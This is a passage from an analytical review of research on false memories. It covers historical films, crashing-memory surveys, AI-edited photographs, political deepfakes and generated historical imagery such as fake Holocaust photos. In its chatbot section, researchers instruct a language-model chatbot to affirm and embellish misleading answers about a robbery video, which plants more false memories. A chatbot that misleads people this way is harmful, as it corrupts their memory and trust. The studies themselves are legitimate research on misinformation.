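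Eisenstein made *October* in 1927 for the tenth anniversary of the revolution, and it shows the assault as another mass charge. Its images have been used in a similar way, although there is less evidence of this. The picture agency Bridgeman Images sells a still from the film under the title *Storming the Winter Palace in Petrograd on 25th October, 1917*. The entry gives 1927 as the date and 1917 as the "shooting date", and its description says the picture comes from the film. The entry could mislead a picture editor who searched by year, though not one who read it carefully.

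Some of what people say about these images is legend. The famous photograph is about seven years older than *October*, although one of Getty's captions implied that it was a still from the film. The popular story that Eisenstein's crew did more damage to the palace than the Bolsheviks had seems to be based on an anecdote about a porter sweeping up broken glass.

A more important claim is that the staged scenes replaced the real event in people's memories. This may well be true, since most Soviet citizens had no other picture of that night. The evidence consists of captions, posters and textbooks, which are good evidence of what Olick calls collective memory. There is hardly any evidence of what he calls collected memory, because no survey recorded what their readers remembered or where they thought the pictures came from.

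### Feature films in history lessons

In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009) had participants study accurate texts about historical topics and watch clips from feature films on the same topics. Some information in the clips agreed with the texts and some contradicted them. A week later, the participants took a test on the texts in which they had to recall the answers themselves.

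Students who read a text and watched a film clip that agreed with it correctly recalled about 50% more than students who only read the text, according to Live Science's *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*. When theclip contradicted the text, students gave the film's version up to half the time.

The test was about the texts, so a student who answered with a detail from the film might only have been writing down whatever came to mind. But many students were confident in their wrong answers, and some said they had read the false detail in the text, which suggests more than guessing. A British Psychological Society digest reports the same errors in a second experiment with 54 students. This failure of source monitoring, in which students attributed a film's detail to a text, occurred even though they knew they were watching Hollywood films.

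Before each clip, the students received no warning, a general warning that popular films can be inaccurate, or a specific warning that identified the particular error. In the film *Amadeus*, for instance, the composer Antonio Salieri secretly commissions Mozart's Requiem, but the real client was a nobleman, Count Walsegg. With a specific warning, viewers would be told that Salieri did not commission the Requiem.

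The general warning did not prevent the errors, but the specific warning substantially reduced the effect of the film's misinformation, according to the paper's abstract. WashU's report, *Historical movies help students learn*, goes further and quotes Andrew Butler as saying that the effect was "completely negated". The abstract's wording is the safer guide. Butler also told Live Science that people might eventually forget the warning and keep the wrong information, which a test after one week could not rule out.

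Teachers often go beyond a general warning and ask the class to find the mistakes. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) tested this exercise in two experiments with the same basic design, in which each film contradicted the text on one point. Telling students to watch for inaccuracies did not reduce the number they later recalled as fact. Students asked to spot the errors noticed only about 35% of them, according to Live Science's *The Oscars*. This is not very surprising, because a student has to remember the right detail from the text at the moment the film shows the wrong one, while also following the plot.

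Students who received feedback on the major errors after trying to find them learned more correct information and almost none of the false information, Duke Today (2012) reported. Higham et al. (2017) found a similar pattern in standard misinformation experiments. Notices given after the false details removed the misinformation effect if they identified the affected test questions, both when people chose between two answers and when they produced their own. A general notice that some misinformation had been present did not remove the effect.

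So a warning seems to help by identifying which detail is wrong. A historian can list the errors in a feature film, which has a limited number of scenes and stays the same for decades, but this is much harder for thousands of clips that appear in the hours after a raid. A notice that only labels a clip as AI-made is closer to the general warning, although these studies did not test such a notice.

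The film experiments have an advantage over most of the studies of doctored photographs and invented news because they showed the false detail in a moving scene with actors and dialogue, and tested people a week later instead of within minutes. They are limited as a guide to political memory because the topics came from history lessons, and the students had little personal stake in details such as who commissioned a requiem. Someone who followed an election closely has many other memories to compare with a false clip but also, as the Irish results suggest, stronger reasons to prefer one version.

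### Surveys about footage that does not exist

On 4 October 1992 an El Al cargo plane crashed into apartment buildings in Amsterdam. Television showed the fire and the rescue work, but nobody had filmed the impact. In *Crashing memories and the problem of 'source monitoring'*, Crombag, Wagenaar and van Koppen (1996) asked Dutch participants whether they had seen the impact on television, and over 60% said they had. According to a Macmillan textbook, the question was about "the television film" of the plane crashing, wording that presupposes the film existed.

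*Crashing Memory 2.0* (Patihis and Loftus, 2016) gives separate results for the two studies in that paper, 55% and 66%, and reports that about 45% gave details of what the film showed. Psychologists now call this method the crashing memory paradigm. When James Ost and colleagues asked in 2002 about footage of the car crash that killed Diana, Princess of Wales, 44% said they had seen it. Other researchers found 55% for a ferry sinking and 36% for a nightclub bombing in Bali.

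The method has also produced false reports of seeing footage of a political killing. A gunman shot dead Pim Fortuyn, a Dutch party leader, as he left a radio interview in May 2002, nine days before a general election. No film of the shooting exists. *Assassination of a controversial politician*, by Jelicic, Smeets and colleagues, describes a study of 83 students in which 63% said they had seen the footage and 23% could give details.

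*Familiarity breeds distortion*, by Ost, Granhag and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how such a survey works. In October 2005 they questioned 150 people in Britain and 150 in Sweden about the bomb that had destroyed a number 30 bus in London's Tavistock Square three months earlier. They asked a third of the participants about footage of the aftermath, which television had shown widely. They asked another third about closed-circuit television (CCTV) footage of the explosion, and the rest about a computerised reconstruction of it. Neither the CCTV footage nor the reconstruction had ever been shown.

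Participants circled "Yes" or "No" to say whether they had seen the footage. Those who circled "Yes" rated their certainty from 1 to 7 and described the sequence of events.

| Footage | UK: had seen it | Sweden: had seen it | UK: certainty | Sweden: certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aftermath (real) | 84% | 50% | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| CCTV of the explosion (did not exist) | 40% | 16% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Computer reconstruction (did not exist) | 28% | 6% | 4.8 | 3.7 |

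The attacks led the news for days in Britain but for only two days in Sweden. Ost and colleagues predicted that people who had seen more coverage would make more false reports, because images of the event would come to mind more easily. The results fit this prediction, but the British participants also had more reason to care about the attacks and seek out information, so the survey can't separate the effect of exposure from that of personal relevance. Either way, the result matters for reenactments because the people who have seen the most genuine coverage of an event may be the most ready to believe they have seen a scene of it that never existed.

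The researchers also tried to separate false memories from looser claims. They asked everyone who reported seeing the CCTV footage or the reconstruction whether the bus was moving at the moment of the explosion, and allowed "Can't remember" as an answer. Of the 45 people who made a false report, 15 gave a definite answer, and the researchers classed them as having false memories. One wrote, "Bus moving normally, then explosion, debris everywhere, chaos". Another described two women and a man getting on, and the man placing a bag by his side.

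The one-third figure is only a rough estimate. People can guess whether a bus was moving, and most of those who gave a definite answer said it was not. But someone who had forgotten that detail might still have pictured the flash, and the researchers acknowledge that their test would have missed such a person.

### Misunderstood questions and agreeable respondents

A "yes" in these surveys may not be a memory error. Someone who had watched hours of coverage of Fortuyn's murder could reasonably take "the film of the shooting" to mean the pictures from just afterwards. Others might say yes because a psychologist has implied that the film exists, and they would feel rude or foolish admitting they had missed it.

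Smeets, Jelicic and colleagues (2006), in *'Of course I remember seeing that film'*, tested how the wording of a question affected whether people reported seeing the Fortuyn footage. They divided 120 people into four groups and worded the question differently for each. When the question was ambiguous, like those in earlier studies, 63% said they had seen the footage. When it specified what the footage showed, 30% said so, whether the question was highly or only slightly suggestive. Even with a neutral question, 27% said they had seen it.

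Patihis and Loftus quote two of the questions. "Did you see the amateur film of the Fortuyn shooting?" produced the 63%, with 33% giving details. The neutral question began "Do you remember whether there was a film", and only 6% of those asked gave false details. They present this as a lesson about suggestive wording. But the two questions that specified the footage differed in suggestiveness and produced the same result, so ambiguity seems to be the bigger problem. Roughly half of the original effect disappears when people know which footage the question is about.

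In *What's behind crashing memories?*, published three years later, Smeets, Telgen and colleagues (2009) asked 88 people about the same footage and then interviewed them thoroughly. Two-thirds said they had seen it, but fewer than 10% gave details that they could not have seen. After the researchers revealed that no footage existed, 81% of those who had claimed to see it said they had not fully understood the question. Another 10%, about six people, still said they had really remembered the images.

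The 81% is probably too high, because "I misunderstood" is also the least embarrassing explanation for having described a film that doesn't exist. Patihis and Loftus avoided this problem by asking more carefully before telling anyone the truth. In a 2011 computer questionnaire, they falsely told 202 students that there was widely shown footage of the crash of United 93, the hijacked plane that came down in a Pennsylvania field on 11 September 2001. About 37% said they had seen it. The next questions offered details to choose from, such as whether the plane came down vertically or slid into the ground, along with the option "I can't remember". The researchers counted 33% of the students as having a false memory because they said they had seen the footage, claimed at least a faint memory of it and chose at least one false detail.

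About forty minutes later, an interviewer went over that day's crashes with each student, made clear that the question was about the one in the field, and repeated that footage existed. The students now had to supply the details themselves, and only 13% met the criteria for a false memory. The drop may be due to the interviewer's care in making the question clear, or to the lack of ready-made details to pick from. The questionnaire had made it easy to pick one, and a few students did so even after saying they had not seen the footage. Embarrassment at being caught out cannot explain the drop, since nobody had yet told the students that the footage did not exist.

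The same experiment shows that the suggestion had an effect. Another 95 students filled in a questionnaire about the human genome instead, and heard of the supposed crash footage only in the interview. Of these students, 3% reported a detailed false memory, compared with 13% of those who had already encountered the suggestion once. Neither group saw a fake video, but two confident statements that the footage existed, less than an hour apart, were enough to make some people describe it. Their descriptions were thin, though, and Patihis and Loftus judge that these memories were fragile and at an early stage of forming.

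The evidence that agreeable people produce the effect is weak. In the United 93 study, students who scored high on social desirability, the wish to make a good impression, were no more likely to have a false memory that lasted through both the questionnaire and the interview. Rassin (2022), in *Suggested false memories of a non-existent film*, ran two studies in which 25.7% and 38% of participants said yes to a leading question about a nonexistent film. He found a link with suggestibility, the tendency to accept what a question implies, but no support for a link with acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, or compliance, the tendency to go along with other people. These results count against the idea that such surveys mostly pick out unusually obliging people. They don't rule out ordinary politeness, which can affect anyone when an expert asks a confident question.

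The effect sometimes fails to appear. Jelicic and colleagues reported one such case in *No, I don't remember seeing video footage* (2006), about the murder of the film-maker Theo van Gogh in Amsterdam in 2004. Applying a percentage from one event to another is therefore risky. When asked a clearly worded question about a heavily covered event, roughly a quarter to a third of people may say they saw footage that does not exist. The share who can describe it under careful questioning is closer to one in ten, and may be lower.

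## Experiments with AI-edited images, deepfakes and chatbots

Experiments with AI-made media mostly reuse the designs of the older studies. AI has made the false material much easier to produce, and in one new experiment a first-year undergraduate produced it. Researchers disagree about whether a generated picture or video distorts memory more than a plain sentence with the same content does.

### Twenty-four photographs and their edited versions

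In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people in the United States 24 photographs and, a few minutes later, a second set of the same scenes. The pictures included everyday scenes such as a wedding, news photographs such as politicians shaking hands, and documentary pictures such as a portrait of an astronaut. Participants had two minutes to swipe through the first set, or about five seconds per picture, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes as a filler task.

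The researchers split participants into four groups of about 50, and each group saw a different second set. A control group saw the original photographs again. Another group saw a set in which the researchers had edited 12 of the 24 photographs with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools. They added a military vehicle to one picture, removed melting ice from another, and in others changed a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity or the time of day. A third group saw the originals as five-second videos, which the researchers made with Luma's Dream Machine, an image-to-video generator. The last group saw videos of the edited set.

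Everyone then answered 24 questions about the original photographs, such as whether they remembered seeing a military presence. Each question came with a copy of the picture in which a mask covered the relevant part. Participants could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. These are the results for the 12 pictures that had an edited version:

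| Second set | Wrong answers | Wrong, per person (of 12) | Correct, per person (of 12) | Confidence in wrong answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 18.9% | 2.3 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Videos of original images | 23.7% | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Edited images | 31.4% | 3.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Videos of edited images | 38.7% | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

In the paper's headline result, videos of edited images led to 2.05 times as many false memories as the original images did, with the average person giving 4.6 wrong answers instead of 2.3. The control group made its 2.3 errors through forgetting and guessing, without any misleading picture, so the edits and animation together added a little over two errors per person. Even in the most affected group, people gave slightly more correct answers than wrong ones.

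Three of the six pairwise differences in wrong answers among the four groups were statistically significant. People who saw edited images or videos of edited images made more errors than the control group, and videos of edited images produced more errors than videos of originals. Editing therefore increased errors in both images and videos. The evidence that animation increases errors is weaker. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that turning images into videos further increases false memories, but they report no significant difference in wrong answers between images and videos, for either the originals or the edited versions.

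Their other measures do give the claim some support. Among people who saw the edits, those who saw them as videos gave fewer correct answers and were more confident in their wrong ones, and both differences were significant. The count of false memories shows a smaller difference partly because some of the lost correct answers became "unsure" instead of wrong.

The four groups did about equally well on the 12 unedited pictures, so the extra errors seem to come from the edits rather than from differences in memory between the groups.

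Edits to people produced the most errors, with 45% wrong answers among those who saw the edited images as videos. Edits to the surroundings, such as the time of day, had the largest relative effect, raising wrong answers from 9.5% in the control group to 33.3%. That is a 3.5-fold increase, although the paper's text gives 2.2 times. The study used only a few pictures of each kind, so another set might easily change the ranking. Younger people made slightly more errors, while distrust of official information and familiarity with AI filters made no reliable difference.

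All of these errors concern a photograph that participants had first seen only minutes earlier, for about five seconds. People build their memory of a political event from many reports and conversations, usually over days or weeks, and they know something about who was involved and how it ended. A participant who wrongly remembered a military vehicle in a street had not necessarily concluded that an army had moved into a city, and the questionnaire had no question about this. The Italian study of the Rome protest came closer to testing memory of a political event because its questions covered the protest itself, including whether anyone was hurt.

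To avoid doing harm, the researchers also chose politicians from countries with little influence on US politics, so participants probably had few memories of their own that could contradict the edits. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that someone who attended a campaign rally could misremember the size of the crowd after seeing an altered picture of it. This is possible, but that person would have hours of first-hand experience to draw on. The experiment is a better model for someone who glanced at the real photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest and later saw the White House's altered version, in which she is crying.

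All four groups saw the second set of images labelled "AI-enhanced", including the control group, whose images had not changed. The instructions had also told participants to expect "filtered" versions and to give feedback on the filter. The edits still increased errors, which suggests, according to the paper, that labels alone may not be enough. But the experiment had no unlabelled group, so it is unclear whether the label reduced the effect, increased it or did nothing.

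The wording also matters, because "enhanced" suggests better lighting or sharper focus, and few people would expect a filter to add a military vehicle. A participant who took the label that way could reasonably use the second picture as evidence of what the first one showed when their memory of the original was vague. Some of the wrong answers may therefore be inferences rather than false memories.

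### Deepfakes of actors and politicians

Gillian Murphy of University College Cork, who led the study of invented scandals in Ireland's abortion referendum, has since run a series of experiments with deepfakes. The experiments test whether participants will claim to remember something that never happened. Unlike in the studies of edited photographs, participants have no original picture to misremember.

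In *Deepfake false memories* (2022), Murphy and Flynn showed 682 people fake news stories as text alone, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake video. Some people reported false memories after seeing a deepfake, but across two experiments the videos did not consistently produce more false memories than the other formats.

Unsigned reader's notes on the study suggest that the effect of format depended on the story. According to 1cademy's *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories" Study* (2021), 377 people saw six stories, including two fake ones about Jim Carrey starring in a remake of *The Shining* and Barack Obama making remarks about Donald Trump. More people reported remembering the film story when it came with a photograph or a deepfake than when it came as text alone, but this was not true of the Obama story, according to 1cademy's *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories"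 Results* (2021). The film result resembles the New Zealand finding that an ordinary photograph makes a false headline seem familiar. Because a still picture also raised the rate, the result doesn't show that deepfakes have a special effect.

The other 305 people read invented stories about Kim Kardashian (1cademy, *Experiment 2 in "Deepfake False Memories" Study*, 2021), so only one of the four invented stories was about a politician.

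In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 people that the study was about opinions of recent film remakes, and presented each of them with four real remakes and two invented ones. Three of the six came with only a short description, such as "In 2008, Will Smith starred in a remake of The Matrix", and the other three came with a description and a short clip. YouTube and Reddit users had made the fake clips by putting one actor's face on another's.

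| Invented remake | "Remembered" from text | "Remembered" from text and deepfake | How convincing the deepfake was (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 39% | 40% | 62 |
| *The Matrix*, with Will Smith | 45% | 39% | 50 |
| *Indiana Jones*, with Chris Pratt | 44% | 42% | 72 |
| *Captain Marvel*, with Charlize Theron | 70% | 75% | 70 |

None of the differences between formats was statistically significant. Participants rated the *Indiana Jones* deepfake the most convincing of the four, yet it was no better remembered than the description alone.

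The average false memory rate was 49% by a generous count, which includes everyone who said they had seen the remake, seen clips of it or only heard of it, and leaves out everyone who was unsure. By the definitions used here, a person who has only "heard of" a remake may have a false belief or may be guessing. The high figure for *Captain Marvel* probably also includes people who were thinking of the real film, which had come out a year before the supposed remake.

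Because the fake clips came from the internet, some participants may also, like Ana, really have seen them before.

These problems matter less for the comparison between text and video, because both groups chose from the same answers. One flaw even favours video, since participants who had just watched a clip of the fake remake could truthfully answer that they had seen clips of it. Even so, the deepfakes did not produce more false memories than text.

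After revealing the study's real purpose, the researchers asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each film was to be real. Fake films averaged about 30 with or without a clip, but a clip raised the average for real films from 62 to 71. So video made the real films more believable but not the fakes, at least when participants knew that some films were fake.

Of the 570 people who completed the survey, 111 admitted that they had not watched the videos, and the researchers excluded them as planned. People on social media can also skip a clip, so the results describe only what happens when people watch.

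### A student's deepfakes of Irish politicians

For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate with no specialised training or equipment to make political deepfakes quickly, using easily available online tools. They wanted to know how well an amateur could do, because many warnings about deepfakes assume that anyone can now make an effective one.

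*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which 443 people living in Ireland saw three stories. The first was a true story about a visit to Gaza by Micheál Martin, the prime minister. The second was an invented scandal about either Simon Harris, a senior member of the government, or Mary Lou McDonald, the leader of the opposition party Sinn Féin. The third was a true story about whichever of the two was not in the scandal. The scandal appeared as text, as an audio recording, or as a video with a headline and text. After each story, participants said whether they remembered the event and how they felt about voting for the politician.

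Hedrih reports that 6% of participants who only read about the scandal falsely remembered it, compared with 14% of those who got an audio or video deepfake and 25% of those who got a better-quality video made with a paid service. According to the paper's abstract, deepfakes were "not consistently more effective than simple text", although these figures seem to show a clear advantage.

Small groups may explain part of this. Dividing 443 people between two scandals and three formats leaves about 74 for each combination, and fewer once the paid version is included. In a group of 74, the gap between 6% and 14% is about six people. The results also varied by politician, so an average across the two scandals can hide the effect of a format that worked in only one.

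The 25% figure still matters because, if better-looking fakes produce more false memories, results from deepfakes an amateur made with free tools will understate the effect of current video generators. But the comparison is only a hint, because it relies on a single higher-quality deepfake, which may differ from the others in more than quality.

The effect on voting was just as uneven. Hedrih reports that the paid-service video reduced participants' willingness to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio version by 31%, while the deepfakes of McDonald had no effect. The abstract gives a smaller maximum reduction of 20%. All these figures reflect what people said moments after a damaging story, outside an actual campaign. Oddly, the audio did more harm to Harris than the better video, even though the video was associated with the most false memories. A fake can apparently damage a politician without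 leaving much of a false memory, and it may also leave a false memory without doing much damage.

When the researchers asked whether any of the stories were false, 76% to 78% of participants correctly picked the scandal. A third also picked a true story, so general suspicion may explain part of this success.

The researchers then told participants the truth, and a week later they ran a follow-up with 300 people. This time participants saw both invented scandals, one of which was new to them. Between 86% and 92% identified the scandal from the first study as fake, depending on whether they had already seen it. Murphy and colleagues found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories.

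The follow-up is good evidence that the debriefing worked. But it can't show how long a false memory would last without a debriefing, because participants had already learned the truth. This limitation matters because few people who see a deepfake on their phone later hear from its maker that it was fake.

A larger experiment from the same university found a much smaller gap between deepfakes and text. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* described it in August 2024. More than 2,000 people saw news stories that included a fake of Harris, Martin or McDonald saying something damaging about housing. Participants "remembered" the fake story about 23% of the time after watching the deepfake and about 22% of the time after reading it as text. Text lowered the intention to vote for the politician by 13%, compared with 4% for video.

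With so many participants, the larger experiment would very likely have detected a gap as large as the one between 6% and 14%. The fakes may have differed in quality, and the housing stories may have been more believable as text than the scandals were. Still, the larger experiment is a good reason not to treat the smaller study's percentages as general rates for text and video.

### Does video add anything to text?

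Many writers have predicted that deepfakes would be unusually good at creating false memories. Source monitoring theory supports this prediction because videos are vivid and rich in visual detail. An older experiment, described by Murphy and colleagues, is also consistent with it. In 2010 Kimberley Wade and her colleagues doctored a video to show a participant cheating in a gambling task. People who watched the video were three times as likely to sign a statement saying they had witnessed the cheating as people who only heard that such a video existed. However, people might have signed because the video looked like proof rather than because they remembered seeing the cheating.

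Text could plausibly create false memories more readily than a photograph or video, because readers have to picture the event themselves and may later mistake what they imagined for a memory. In a study of false childhood memories, misleading text persuaded 80% of participants that they had once taken a hot-air balloon ride, whereas a doctored photograph persuaded 50%. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the same explanation could apply to films, although their experiment did not measure what people imagined.

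Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed the evidence published up to April 2024. Their search produced 2,004 papers, of which 22 were relevant experiments or surveys. Only six compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation:

- Two tested memory, and neither found a consistent advantage for deepfakes. These were the 2022 paper on fake news stories and the study of film remakes.
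- Two by Michael Hameleers, one of them with colleagues, found that people did not consider political deepfakes more credible than the same kind of misinformation in text.
- Two others, by Hwang and colleagues and by Lee and Shin, found that people rated false messages as more vivid and credible when they came as deepfakes.

The study *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* used deepfakes that the researchers made with industry partners and a professional actor. Participants found them about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. Participants also often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a leading figure from their own party in a scandal.

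Ching and colleagues conclude that warnings about deepfakes go well beyond the evidence. That is a fair reading of these studies, but finding that deepfakes have no consistent advantage over text does not rule out some advantage, and several features of the experiments make one difficult to detect.

Researchers describe deepfake experiments as comparing video with text, but participants in the deepfake groups usually got the text as well. The experiments therefore tested what a video adds for someone who has already read the claim. If a sentence says that Will Smith starred in a remake of *The Matrix*, the clip adds little except what he looked like in it. On social media, people often see a clip with a vague caption or none, so the clip has to convey the whole claim.

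The kind of claim may matter even more. A transcript preserves most of a politician's invented statement because the statement is mainly words. The size of a crowd or the expression on a prisoner's face is harder to put into words, and altered photographs change details like these. This could explain why editing photographs had a clear effect in *Synthetic Human Memories* while adding video to news stories usually did not. But the photograph experiment had no text group, and people who read "a military vehicle was parked in the street" might have made just as many errors as those who saw one.

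Researchers also measured different outcomes. A person can find a clip vivid and credible while knowing that they had never heard of the event before. A deepfake can also change viewers' opinions even if they don't believe it. Petrova (2026) studies this effect in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, and *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* tests it for judgments of guilt. Evidence that deepfakes damage reputations therefore does not show whether they distort memory.

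Only four of the 20 experiments in the review tested the quality of their deepfakes by checking how credible they were, and none studied whether resolution, sound or visible errors changed the effect. When a deepfake has no effect in an experiment without such a check, the reason may be that deepfakes don't work or that this one was poorly made. The technology has improved greatly since most of these clips were made, so the findings of no effect are more reliable for deepfakes from 2018 to 2024 than for current ones.

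Timing may matter most for memory, but none of the 22 studies measured a deepfake's effect after a delay. A text and a video could have the same effect after five minutes but not after two months, if people forget the wording of an article sooner than a striking image. Ching and colleagues also raise the possibility of a *sleeper effect*, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people remember it but forget why they discounted it. For example, a viewer might at first dismiss a clip because the account that posted it looked unreliable, but later remember only the scene.

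The evidence on memory also comes largely from one research group. Murphy co-wrote the review, both memory studies in it and the later experiments on Irish politicians, so agreement between these papers is not independent replication. This overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, and her group preregistered its film study and published the data.

A better test would separate the effect of a fake's words from the effect of its format. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* shows one way to do this. In its first experiment, participants judged which of 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden were real. Half were fabricated, and the speeches were presented in seven combinations of text, sound and video. A memory experiment could use the same design without warning participants that some speeches are fake, then ask them a month later what each president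 had said.

None of the AI experiments described here showed people a fully generated scene of a real political event, such as the clip of Venezuelans kneeling in the street, and then tested how they remembered the event. The edited photographs began as real pictures, and the Irish deepfakes showed politicians speaking. The nearest evidence on invented scenes of real events is still the research on historical films.

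Even if video and text affect each person equally, video could do more damage by reaching more people. In one study in the review, participants were more willing to share deepfakes than cruder video fakes or fake audio. Laboratory experiments give every format the same audience, so they don't measure this difference in reach.

### Chatbots that insert false details

If text alone can distort memory, chatbots are relevant too, because they can write for one person at a time and respond to what that person says. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots' effect on memory with 200 people who watched a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop.

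The researchers then divided the participants into four groups. A control group went straight to the memory test. A second group first answered 25 written questions, five of which were misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The fourth talked to a chatbot based on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone answered yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot told them they were correct and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle.

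Everyone answered questions about the video immediately afterward and again a week later. The percentages are the average share of the five false details that people accepted:

| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written questions | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

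The paper in places describes 36.4% as the share of users misled by the last chatbot, but it is a share of answers. On average, people in that group accepted 1.8 of the five false details, compared with 0.5 in the control group. Results for the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from those for the written questions, so the chat format probably mattered less than the feedback. When what seems to be a police system tells a person that an answer is correct, the person has a new reason to trust that answer.

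This study is unusually useful because it tested people again after a week. The false memories from the agreeable chatbot had not faded, and people remained more confident in them than the control group was in its own errors. But the chatbot group went from making more than three times as many errors as the control group to 1.8 times as many, because the control group's errors nearly doubled. Those people had perhaps forgotten parts of the video or picked up false details from the first memory test. An experiment lasting only a few minutes would have missed this change, and the same could happen with the edited photographs.

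The second chatbot study used written news instead of a crime video. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to one of five conditions. Some read an honest or misleading AI-written summary, others discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. The misleading versions mixed false points with accurate ones.

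Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, including five about the false points. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot made the most errors and recognised the fewest true points. The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. The paper's abstract says it increased false memories, while Hedrih says the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

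People in the robbery study became more confident in their false memories, whereas those who discussed an article with a misleading chatbot ended up less confident in their memories overall. This may be because the police chatbot praised people's answers, while the other chatbot contradicted an article people had just read. A chatbot that contradicts a reliable source may also do harm by making people doubt accurate memories.

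One of the three articles was about elections in Thailand, and the others were about drug development and shoplifting in Britain. Each condition had 36 people, so only 12 in each had read about the elections. That is too few to tell whether the results differ for political news, and the American participants had little reason to care who won. Someone asking a chatbot about an election in their own country would know more about it, but might also be more willing to accept a false detail that suited their side.

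## Generated scenes of political history on public platforms

None of the experiments so far used a fully generated scene of a real political event, but such scenes are common on social media. Journalists, memorial staff and fact-checkers have counted and described them and tested the tools that make them. We know from their work what kinds of history people generate and, in a few cases, how often the videos have been played.

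### Dead leaders in Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 as an app that combined a video generator with a feed for sharing the results. People downloaded it a million times in five days. OpenAI required living people to opt in before others could use their likeness. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter from an Australian university, pointed out that this rule did not cover the dead. It was therefore easier to make a fake video of John F. Kennedy than of a sitting president.

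Within three weeks, users had made videos of Kennedy, Malcolm X and Diana, Princess of Wales, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and saying racist things. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) described one of him swearing during his most famous speech.

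King's estate complained, and on 16 October OpenAI blocked new videos of him. The company said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately control how others use a relative's likeness. Other estates could also ask OpenAI to stop such depictions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025), although RMIT noted that OpenAI limited this right to the "recently deceased".

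Most of these clips probably have little effect on people's memory of King. Elizabeth Loftus told Requarth (2026), a neuroscientist who writes about memory, that people can easily reject an implausible picture of themselves, such as one of them in a Siberian prison. A clip of King robbing a shop is about as implausible. A changed sentence in a real speech is more likely to cause a memory error, because the setting, the voice and most of the words are familiar. For King's speeches, at least, the genuine recording is easy to find.

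The opt-out also has little to do with accuracy. It gives heirs control over a likeness, as California law does for 70 years after a celebrity's death. An estate could use it to block an accurate reenactment that embarrassed the family, or to approve a flattering but false one.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power and a focus on robotics research, and did not mention the disputes over historical figures. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the version available to other companies' software. The closure did not remove clips that users had posted elsewhere, and people can make similar ones with other generators.

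### Invented photographs of the camps

Fake photographs of Nazi concentration camps appeared in spring 2025 and multiplied over the following months, according to CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026). One shows an emaciated, apparently blind man standing in the snow at Flossenbürg. Another, which went viral, shows a little girl with curly hair on a tricycle. The people who posted it said she was a 13-year-old from Berlin who died at Auschwitz.

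German memorials responded on 13 January 2026 with an open letter, published in full in Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). FAZ's *KI-Fakes zum Holocaust* (2026) reports that more than 30 memorials, foundations and initiatives backed it, including the memorials at Buchenwald, Dachau and Bergen-Belsen. According to the letter, "content farms" post emotional fake pictures to earn advertising money, while other people use such pictures to blur the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator.

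The signatories asked platforms to search for such content instead of waiting for complaints, and to let users report it as misinformation. They also wanted platforms to stop paying the accounts that post it, to work with memorials to detect it, and to label everything made with AI. The German government supported the appeal, as CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery* reported.

The letter relied on examples. Seven months later, Possin, in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history"), provided a count for the memorial at the former Neuengamme camp in Hamburg. He collected 50 AI-made images and 50 AI-made videos that appeared on Facebook between June and August 2026, and recorded what each one showed:

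| What the post showed | Share of 100 posts |
|---|---|
| Prisoners in striped clothing | 81% |
| Barbed wire or fences | 69% |
| Wooden barracks from outside | 65% |
| Perpetrators | 41% |
| Allied soldiers | 40% |
| Prisoners helping or comforting one another | 33% |
| Prisoners grateful to their liberators or receiving their help | 28% |
| Dead or badly injured prisoners | 11% |
| Forced labour | 10% |

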